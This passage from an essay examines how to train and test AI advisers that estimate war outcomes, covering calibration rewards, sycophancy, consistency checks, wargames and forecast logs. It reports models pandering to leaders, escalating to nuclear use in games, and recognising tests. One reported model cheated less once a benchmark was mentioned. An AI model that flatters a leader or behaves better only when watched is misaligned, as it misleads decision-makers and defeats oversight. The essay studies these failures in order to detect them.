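Training with the combined reward also made the model's confidence more consistent. Its confidence varied less when it reached the same answer through different reasoning, and it was less likely to be highly confident in two contradictory answers. The five models asked about Iran were inconsistent in a related way, giving probabilities for war and diplomacy that added up to well over 100%. Damani and colleagues also found that giving confident answers more weight in a vote improved accuracy, which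 could help staff who run an adviser many times on the same question.

The method had a larger drawback in one mathematics experiment. Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on 500 examples of how to analyze its own uncertainty. This version had the best calibration, but its accuracy on unfamiliar subjects fell significantly, possibly because the extra training erased some of what it had learned earlier.

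*RL-ARC* (October 2026) builds on this work. It still combines correctness with the Brier score, but it also uses the confidence a model expresses while it reasons. If an adviser wrote "this could go either way" halfway through its analysis and "90%" at the end, a developer could use that mismatch to spot unjustified certainty.

### Learning from settled questions

Training a model to forecast takes a simpler reward, because the model doesn't have to choose an answer and then rate its confidence in it. A developer can collect questions whose outcomes are known, give the model only news from before each outcome, and penalize each forecast by its Brier loss. Forecasting companies already train models to forecast. The best set of five forecasts that Aitchison and colleagues found included two from a model trained for forecasting, although that doesn't show how much of the model's skill came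 from the training.

Leakage could do more damage in training than in testing. If some of the articles reveal what happened, the model earns the highest reward by finding the outcome and claiming near certainty. It may then learn to search for revealed outcomes instead of weighing evidence. In a real crisis, no article can reveal the outcome, but the model could still claim near certainty.

Another problem is that there are few wars to train on. Suppose the true chance of some outcome is 60%, and a model must learn to forecast 60% instead of 70%. The better forecast lowers the expected Brier loss by only 0.1², or 0.01. On a single question, luck has a much larger effect. The 70% forecast does better by 0.07 if the event happens and worse by 0.13 if it doesn't. The model would need about 400 independent questions before the average difference was twice its typical random error, but Clauset's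 record of wars between states contains only 95 wars in 180 years.

A developer could write 50 questions about each war, but the answers would not be independent. If the neighbor's generals desert, for example, that may determine whether the government falls, the fighting stops and the blockade ends. Forecasting monthly violence, sanctions and ceasefires would supply many more cases, and a strategy game such as Freeciv could supply almost any number. But the developer would then be relying on what the model learns from those cases to carry over to decisions about starting a war.

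Forecasts about war also take a long time to score. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July. If a president had asked GPT-5.4 Thinking in March about the six months after an attack, OpenAI would have replaced it as its flagship before anyone could score the answer. Developers can use questions that are settled sooner, such as whether the neighbor's generals will desert within a month, but a model could become good at those and still misjudge how the war ends.

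### When the advice changes the answer

Scoring becomes even harder when a president acts on the forecast. Suppose an adviser wrongly gives an attack a 10% chance of success and talks the president out of it. Nobody finds out that the attack would have worked, so training can't correct the mistake. The attacks that take place are a biased sample, since presidents tend to order them when secret intelligence looks favorable. A model trained on the results of those attacks could learn to overestimate the chance that attacks in general will succeed.

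An adviser's forecast can also be self-fulfilling. In a hypothetical example, a president asks how likely war with a neighboring country is. If the adviser says 90%, the president strikes first, and war follows 95% of the time. If it says 50%, the president negotiates, and war follows 50% of the time.

| Forecast | What the president does | Actual chance of war | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
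| 90% | Strikes first | 95% | 0.05 |
| 50% | Negotiates | 50% | 0.25 |

The forecast that starts more wars gets the better score. The earlier proof doesn't rule this out because it applies only if *p* stays the same whatever the adviser reports. A developer should therefore avoid rewarding an adviser for the accuracy of forecasts that leaders have acted on. It is safer to score the adviser on settled historical questions, or on forecasts that nobody sees until the outcome is known.

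### Why a scoring rule won't stop flattery

Calibration training removes one reason for an adviser to exaggerate, but rewarding users' approval can create another. The penalty for a misreport is the squared difference between the reported and actual estimates, (*q* − *p*)², so adding five percentage points subtracts only 0.0025 from the reward. Suppose approval adds 0.002 for each point by which the adviser raises its estimate of success. Raising 40% to 50% then adds 0.02 for approval and subtracts 0.01 for inaccuracy, and this net gain of 0.01 is the largest possible. Raising it to 60% adds 0.04 and subtracts 0.04, leaving no gain.

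Making the accuracy penalty ten times larger would shrink the exaggeration to one point, but would not eliminate it as long as users' approval still rewarded it. The safest course is to train the model's probability estimates without users' ratings and use those ratings, if at all, only for matters such as clarity.

Developers can also train directly against sycophancy. In consistency training, they ask the model a question without stating an opinion and record its answer, say 40%. They then add remarks such as "I'm certain they'll fold" or "I doubt this will work" to the question and train the model to keep answering 40%. This doesn't require knowing the right answer, which makes the method attractive for questions about war. But if 40% was a poor estimate, the model learns to keep giving it under pressure.

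Developers can also train a model on thousands of synthetic examples. Each example pairs a question that has a known answer with a randomly assigned opinion, so the opinion doesn't help predict the answer. Developers then reward the model for answering correctly. Wei and colleagues (2023), cited by Atwell and colleagues, found that simple examples like these reduce sycophancy. Using known answers prevents the model from copying its own errors, but it also limits the training to questions that are already settled.

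### Less flattery, more suggestibility

Atwell and colleagues tried two kinds of training on the smallest Llama model in their study. For the first, BayesSFT, they picked the 600 cases in which the model's probability had been most consistent with its earlier answers under Bayes' rule. They then trained the model to give the same probability whether it was given no opinion, a stranger's opinion or the user's, which is a form of consistency training. For the second, BayesDPO, they showed the model pairs of probabilities and rewarded the more consistent one.

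The table gives the shifts in log-odds, and what the total shift would do to an estimate of 40%.

| Training | Stranger's opinion instead of none | User's opinion instead of a stranger's | User's opinion instead of none | 40% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 68% |
| BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 59% |
| BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 57% |

BayesSFT almost eliminated the model's tendency to yield more to the user than to a stranger, but it made the model much easier for strangers to sway. In a war cabinet, such an adviser would no longer flatter the president, but it would agree with whichever official spoke last. Staff who measured only how much more the model yielded to users than to strangers would think the training had nearly solved the problem.

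The results also depended on how the researchers asked the questions. When they asked each one five times and let the answers vary, BayesSFT increased the total shift from 0.51 to 0.77, while BayesDPO reduced it to 0.34. BayesDPO therefore looks more promising, though both results come from one very small model.

Atwell and colleagues also tried recalibration, which corrects probabilities after the model has given them. They compared the model's starting probabilities, given before it saw the evidence, with how often the outcomes happened. From this they worked out a correction to the odds, then applied the same correction to the model's later estimates. This made the probabilities more consistent with Bayes' rule, whereas correcting only the starting probabilities made them less consistent.

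Recalibration barely reduces the flattery, however. Suppose the model starts at 50% when the record supports 40%, so recalibration multiplies its odds by two-thirds. The evidence raises its estimate to 67%, or to 80% if the president sounds enthusiastic. The recalibrated figures are 57% and 73%, so the president's enthusiasm doubles the odds both before and after recalibration. In the data, the larger Llama model's total shift was 0.55 both before and after recalibration.

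### Staying open to correction

Training a model to ignore opinions may also teach it to ignore information. Neither of Atwell and colleagues' measures shows whether the trained model would still accept a correct objection from a user. It might not, since in Shapira and colleagues' experiments, making models less sycophantic also made them worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources.

Developers can reduce this danger by including training cases in which the model should change its estimate. In the example of the indebted neighbor, the president's boast should not change the adviser's estimate, but the recording of the finance minister should raise it. Training on both cases would reward the adviser for telling them apart. It is hard to decide how much a piece of intelligence should change the estimate, because experts may disagree and the developer may not be allowed to see real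 examples.

One way around this is to train on artificial problems for which Bayes' rule gives an exact answer. Qiu and colleagues trained language models to imitate the predictions of an ideal Bayesian calculation, and the benefits seemed to extend beyond the training task. This is encouraging because a model that has learned how much weight to give evidence has less need of a separate rule against flattery. But real intelligence reports don't come with exact likelihoods.

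### From the exercise to the war room

Developers can't train a model on every possible crisis, so what it learns has to carry over to quite different situations. The evidence that calibration carries over is mixed. On unfamiliar questions, Damani and colleagues' model had less than half the calibration error of the one trained only on right answers. But its error was still 0.21, seven times as high as on questions like those it had practiced. All of those questions also had answers that somebody already knew. A model can learn to notice when a relevant paragraph is missing, but that doesn't show it can judge its uncertainty about what an enemy cabinet will decide next month, which no text reveals.

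Resistance to flattery can be just as patchy: Claude Fable 5 hardly pandered in conversation but did so when given a task.

Two Anthropic publications address how well such training carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained an older Claude model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the model's own misbehavior on a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Jack Lindsey was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

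These findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model directly on cases resembling their test, and its score on that test improved but its results on separate audits did not, which is the kind of narrow learning Lindsey describes. Their training had wider effects when it dealt with the reasons for good behavior or with someone else's problem, but they had to search for those methods. Lindsey's statement is therefore the better guide to what a developer should expect by default.

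The results from Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a developer training a war adviser should not rely on thousands of quiz questions that begin with "I believe". The model might learn to resist that phrase and still defer to the claims in a president's draft speech. The developer could instead have the model coach an imaginary aide who has to tell a president that the odds are bad, and explain why the aide should not soften them. The training could also include long arguments, requests for memos and secret reports of varying quality. These suggestions are an extrapolation, because the study examined misconduct in dilemmas, not the accuracy of probabilities under pressure.

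Later training can also undo earlier gains, as it did with the calibration of GPT-4's token probabilities. A defense ministry may want to train its adviser further on an archive of the ministry's memos, so that it learns their vocabulary and format. If the officials who wrote the memos softened bad news for their ministers, the model may learn to soften it too.

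## Testing an AI adviser before and during use

A government should test the exact system its staff will use, with the same prompt and tools. A developer's account of how it trained a model doesn't show how the finished adviser will behave, because later training, a new prompt or a different search tool can change its answers. Some tests compare the adviser's answers with one another and take only days, but calibration tests take months because testers must wait for the outcomes.

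### One file and three presidents

In a changed-wish test, testers give an adviser the same intelligence file several times and change only what the president seems to want. The president is eager to attack in one version, reluctant in another and silent in a third. The adviser should give the same estimate each time, because the president's wishes are not evidence about the enemy. As in BASIL, testers measure any difference in log-odds. On that scale, a move from 2% to 4% (0.71) is far larger than a move from 50% to 52% (0.08).

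An adviser that never changed its estimate would pass, so testers should also add news to the file that ought to change it. In the invented example below, the question is whether the neighbor's government will accept the president's terms within six months of an attack. One added report, the recording of the finance minister warning that the money will run out by winter, triples the odds of acceptance. The other, which reveals a large foreign loan, cuts the odds to a third of what they were.

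| File | Correct estimate | President silent | President eager | President reluctant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 40% | 45% | 38% |
| With the minister's warning | 67% | 65% | 72% | 55% |
| With the foreign loan | 18% | 20% | 34% | 19% |

With the original file, an eager president shifts this adviser's estimate by only 0.2 in log-odds, which testers might excuse. When the file includes the loan, the same eagerness shifts the estimate by 0.72, from 20% to 34%. The adviser's main fault is that it plays down news the president won't like, and a test without new evidence would have missed this.

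A language model's answers vary from run to run, so testers can't learn much from one answer per version. If the answers to a single prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, testers need about 100 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2. They should spread the runs over dozens of files, because an adviser that behaves well on one crisis may behave badly on another. Some versions should ask for a memo instead of an estimate, because the models that Botas and colleagues tested pandered more when given a task. Someone who doesn't know which president the adviser was answering should also count the reasons it gives on each side, because it might keep its estimate steady but leave out objections.

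In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) came close to this design with a wargame about American and Chinese vessels near Taiwan. They compared 214 national security experts with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In some runs, they left the president's priorities out of the models' briefing. These were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. Including them made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, and made GPT-4 and GPT-4o less likely to hold fire until fired upon.

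That isn't necessarily flattery, because a president's priorities should affect a recommendation, and more shooting may have seemed a reasonable way to protect the crew. Lamparth and colleagues also recorded actions instead of probabilities, so their experiment doesn't show whether the president's wishes changed the models' forecasts.

### Numbers that have to agree

Testers can catch some errors without knowing the outcome. They can ask about a claim and its opposite in separate conversations, much as Friedman did with officials, and check that the two probabilities add up to 100%. They can also check that extending a deadline never lowers the probability that something happens by then. A government that accepts terms within three months has also accepted them within six, so an adviser that gives 30% for three months and 25% for six is inconsistent.

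Conditional forecasts allow a further check. If an adviser gives a 50% chance of an attack, a 34% chance of acceptance if there is one and a 20% chance if there isn't, its overall chance of acceptance must be

0.5 × 0.34 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.27

Causal forecasts need not obey this rule, because they leave out whatever the attack would reveal about the situation.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested ten rules of this kind. It counted a failure when two answers were at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to a claim and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed on 58% of pairs of opposite claims taken from forecasting platforms and 52% of those based on news articles. On the rule about deadlines, it failed 27% and 18% of the time, respectively.

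Newer systems still have the problem. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and asked it related questions separately. The probabilities it gave for a claim and its opposite typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%. The researchers then trained a smaller model to read all the related forecasts and their reasoning, and revise the forecasts together. This cut the inconsistencies by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138.

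Without the reasoning, the improvement in the Brier score fell to 2.7%. Adjusting the numbers to fit the rules removed every inconsistency but improved the score by only 2.8%. A staff that finds a contradiction should therefore read both analyses before changing either number, since one analysis may contain a fact that the other lacks.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models scored very well on two similar checks. The most likely explanation for the difference is that those models assigned probabilities to several outcomes of the same event, and a model that can see its other answers can easily make them consistent. Testers should ask each question in a new conversation, because a president, a general and an aide will not all ask their questions in the same conversation.

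Consistent forecasts can still be useless. An adviser that answered 50% to every question would pass the checks on opposites and deadlines. In tests by Paleka and colleagues, breaking the rule on conditional forecasts was correlated with worse Brier scores (0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions). For opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. The check on opposites is the simplest and can reveal a fault, but it is a poor guide to overall accuracy, and the conditional check is a better one. Both results come from a small group of models that are now old.

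### Eighty-five forecasts

To find out whether an adviser is calibrated, testers need to write questions about current conflicts, record the adviser's answers before anyone knows the outcomes, and score the answers as the outcomes become known. This way, the adviser can't have seen the outcomes in its training data. The person who decides whether an event happened should not see the forecasts. Testers should compare the adviser's scores with those of human analysts answering the same questions, and with the score from always forecasting the base rate.

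Suppose an adviser rates many claims at 90%, but only 80% of such claims really come true. The number of claims needed to detect this is

*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 85

The 1.96 limits the risk of wrongly flagging a calibrated adviser to about 5%, the usual standard for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives testers an 80% chance of catching the overconfident one (80% power). Of 85 claims, 76 or 77 should come true if the adviser is calibrated, and 71 or fewer would come true by chance only about 4% of the time.

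| Stated probability | True frequency | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 24 |
| 90% | 80% | 85 |
| 90% | 85% | about 320 |
| 60% | 50% | about 190 |
| 1% | 2% | about 980 |

Testers would detect gross overconfidence like that of the officials in Friedman's study within a few dozen forecasts. They would need hundreds to detect small errors, and more to resolve doubt about tail risks. The table counts only forecasts at one stated probability, so if a tenth of an adviser's forecasts are at 90%, testers need about 850 questions to collect 85 of them.

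Wars can't supply that many. At the rate in Clauset's record, 85 new wars between states would take about 160 years. Asking several questions about each war doesn't solve the problem, since the answers are not independent. If testers ask 10 questions about each of 9 wars, and the outcomes within a war have a correlation of 0.3, the 90 questions contain about as much information as

90 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 24

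independent ones.

Testers therefore need stand-in questions, which are easy to find. Yuan and colleagues used a test set of 1,587 questions that ForecastBench had released in eight weeks, most of them about data series. Paleka and colleagues had a language model write questions from news articles and collected 2,621 that resolved within two months. Because articles mostly report things that happened, "yes" would have been the right answer too often, so the researchers also had the model swap other people, places or organizations into the questions.

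Automatic scoring introduces errors. Paleka and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of their recorded outcomes were wrong. But if 5% were wrong, perfectly calibrated 90% forecasts would appear to come true only 86% of the time, so people should check the most important outcomes themselves.

The best stand-in questions resemble the president's decision in that the answer depends on people who are watching and reacting to each other. Testers could ask whether a ceasefire will hold for 30 days, whether a government under sanctions will release a prisoner, or whether two rivals will meet for talks by a given date. If an adviser is badly overconfident on these questions, a president should not trust it on war. Doing well on them is necessary for that trust, but the adviser could still be wrong about how a war ends, and there is hardly any record for checking those forecasts.

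### Pressure that builds up

A president who dislikes an estimate can ask again, and the Pander Score doesn't cover repeated objections. If each objection raised an adviser's estimate by 0.1 in log-odds, the first would move it from 40% to 42%, a change few tests would detect, but after twelve objections it would reach 69%.

Testers can script a conversation of 20 or 30 turns in which an imaginary president objects, expresses disappointment, claims that the whole cabinet disagrees and then announces a decision. The adviser restates its probability every few turns. The president offers no new facts until near the end, when a real piece of intelligence tests whether the adviser still changes its estimate when it should. Testers then give the same facts to a fresh copy of the adviser without the argument. Any difference between the two final estimates is the effect of the pressure.

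To measure the effect of rank, testers can run the same script with a junior analyst, a general and the president as the speaker. The file should state that all three have read the same intelligence. Otherwise an adviser could reasonably assume the president knows more than the analyst.

### Nuclear threats in 21 games

Wargames can test models in long confrontations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises at King's College London, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing the leaders of rival states. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next action and announced an intention. It then chose its real action from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

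Both sides engaged in nuclear signaling, such as alerts and demonstrations, in 95% of the games, and at least one side did in all of them. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a rule that simulated accidents made its action more extreme than the one it had chosen. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

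Short tests could have missed some of GPT-5.2's behavior. In games without a deadline, it lost every time against its rivals and rarely used nuclear weapons. With a deadline, it won 75% of its games and used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them. In one game it held back for 18 turns before launching a large nuclear attack. Payne didn't assign deadlines separately from the scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change. Even so, anyone testing a war adviser should include crises in which time runs out.

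Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that wargames exist to study human judgment, and that models playing each other provide data about models but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They aren't surprised that the models escalated, since the classic books on nuclear strategy are full of threats and resolve, governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and much less has been written about how to accept a defeat.

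A president shouldn't read Payne's results as a forecast of the next crisis. That is not a reason to avoid using games to test an AI adviser, because a government running such a test wants data about the model. A more serious problem is that Payne's models were playing leaders who wanted to win. A model might threaten nuclear war in that role and still give a president sober advice.

### What the prompt and the players change

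How a model behaves in a game also depends on its instructions. In Wolfe (2026), *Playing the Adversary*, ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defense attachés and other senior officers in an invented Arctic crisis. Its prompt included a penalty for escalation, and it never made a nuclear threat. Experts on Russia found it more measured than the Kremlin. Wolfe thinks the penalty was one likely reason, but nobody ran the game without it. The experiment by Lamparth and colleagues did make such a comparison, and telling GPT-3.5 to avoid escalation, among other priorities, came with more shooting. A staff can't assume that an instruction to be careful will have the intended effect without testing it.

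The names of the countries can also affect a model's advice. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* describes a test with 400 scenarios and more than 60,000 questions and answers. Some models favored escalation much more than others, and all of them were more likely to recommend it to the United States, Britain or France than to Russia or China. Testers can check for this by swapping the countries' names in an otherwise identical file. Real countries differ, so a change in the estimate isn't always a mistake, but the adviser should be able to explain it.

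Games can also test how people use an adviser, as long as the testers measure the right thing. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes a game in which six people worked with AI assistants on an invented geopolitical crisis. The players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average. Everyone who answered the survey agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", and three-quarters said it had helped. Probably only four people answered, since three-quarters of six isn't a whole number.

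None of this measured the assistant's accuracy. The countries were fictional, and Brennan and colleagues welcomed the model's tendency to make things up because the game needed plausible invented details. Players could also choose their assistant's character, with options including "Pacifist" and "Aggressor". That may be useful in an exercise, but it would let a president largely determine the advice he or she received. Only one player, the most experienced with AI, asked the assistant for its sources and reasoning.

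### Why a move is not a forecast

A model's choice to launch a missile in a game depends on both its estimate of success and the value it places on each outcome, so nobody can work out the estimate from the choice alone. One model might launch with an estimated 10% chance of success because it expects certain defeat otherwise, while another might refuse at 60% because failure would be too terrible. The choice also can't be given a Brier score, because a move can't turn out to be true or false.

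In Payne's games, each model had to forecast its rival's next action before choosing its own. On a scale where nuclear signaling starts at 125 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000, Claude's forecasts in games without deadlines missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. In games with deadlines, some forecasts failed badly. Gemini once wrote in its analysis that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but it forecast only a nuclear threat, and GPT-5.2 attacked.

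Testers could build on this part of the design by having an AI adviser give human players probabilities before each turn for events that turn will decide, such as whether the other team will attack a port. An evening of play would yield dozens of forecasts, and the testers could make some players eager and others reluctant. As with Freeciv, a good score would show skill at predicting the game, which is easier to obtain than skill at predicting a war.

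### When the model suspects a test

An AI adviser may behave differently if it realizes that a test scenario is fictional. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's work.

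Models can also tell tests from real use quite well when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models records of tests and of real use. Given one of each, the models would pick out the test about 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three big American developers did best. The researchers point out that recognizing a test can distort the results in either direction. A model may behave better because it is being watched or worse because nobody will get hurt.

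A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave differently. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. A correct explanation of the test's purpose and an incorrect one moved its results substantially in opposite directions.

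At least one newer model may behave differently simply because it is being tested. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes adding a line about a benchmark to a task that tempted models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single task. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

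Changed-wish tests are especially easy for a model to recognize. A file that opens with "I'm certain they'll fold" is an obvious test for flattery, and a model that recognizes it may keep its estimate there but change it to please a real president. Testers should hide the test's purpose by putting the president's wishes where they would normally appear, such as in a speech or the margin of a draft. They can also reuse real staff requests with the details changed, and ask a separate model which files look like tests and rewrite those.

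Live forecasting questions are harder to game, because recognizing a test doesn't reveal what will happen next month. A model might still answer more carefully when a question looks like a test. Staff can check for this by comparing the model's scores on test questions with its scores on similar questions from everyday use, which requires keeping a record of both.

### A record the leader can see

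No test before use covers everything, and developers keep checking their models afterward. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke failures. For a war adviser, the most important monitoring is a log of every estimate it gives. The invented entry below shows what staff should record.

| Item | Entry |
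|---|---|
| Question | Will the neighbor's government sign the written terms by September 1? |
| Adviser | Model version, prompt, search tools and number of runs |
| Estimate as the president worded the question | 41% with an attack, 20% without |
| Estimate with neutral wording | 34% with an attack, 20% without |
| Main assumption | The generals probably stay loyal (80%) |
| Decision | No attack |
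| Outcome | Not signed |
| Score | 0.04 for the 20%; none for the forecast with an attack |

Comparing answers to the president's wording and the neutral wording continues the changed-wish test during ordinary use. In this entry, the estimate was 0.3 higher in log-odds with the president's wording. A single gap of that size could be chance, but an average gap that large over 50 questions would mean that the adviser's estimates shift with the president's wishes. The staff can then give the president the neutral figure until someone fixes the problem.

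The system should log every forecast automatically. If staff choose what to log, they can ask the adviser the same question ten times and keep only the answer they like, or discard forecasts that embarrassed someone. An office that doesn't depend on the president's favor, such as an inspector general with the necessary clearances, should hold the log and judge whether the predicted events happened. It should also mark the forecasts that leaders acted on and report them separately, since acting on a forecast can help make it come true.

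The president should see the adviser's record next to each new estimate, in a form as short as "Of 100 claims this adviser rated at about 80%, 60 came true." The record must include the number of claims, because a low score on only a few claims is a weak reason for distrust. A calibrated adviser would get 6 or fewer right out of 10 such claims about 12% of the time, but would almost never get 60 or fewer right out of 100. The record should also separate short-term questions from those about how wars end. Otherwise, hundreds of correct estimates about shipping and ceasefires will hide how rarely the adviser has been tested on the president's question.

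When the developer releases a new model, the adviser's old record no longer applies. The staff should repeat the changed-wish and coherence tests, which take days, and run both versions side by side on live questions until the new one has its own record. The government should also decide in advance what would make it stop using the adviser, for instance if its 90% forecasts come true significantly less than 80% of the time. Agreeing on such a rule will be much harder during a war, when the adviser may be telling the president what he wants to hear.
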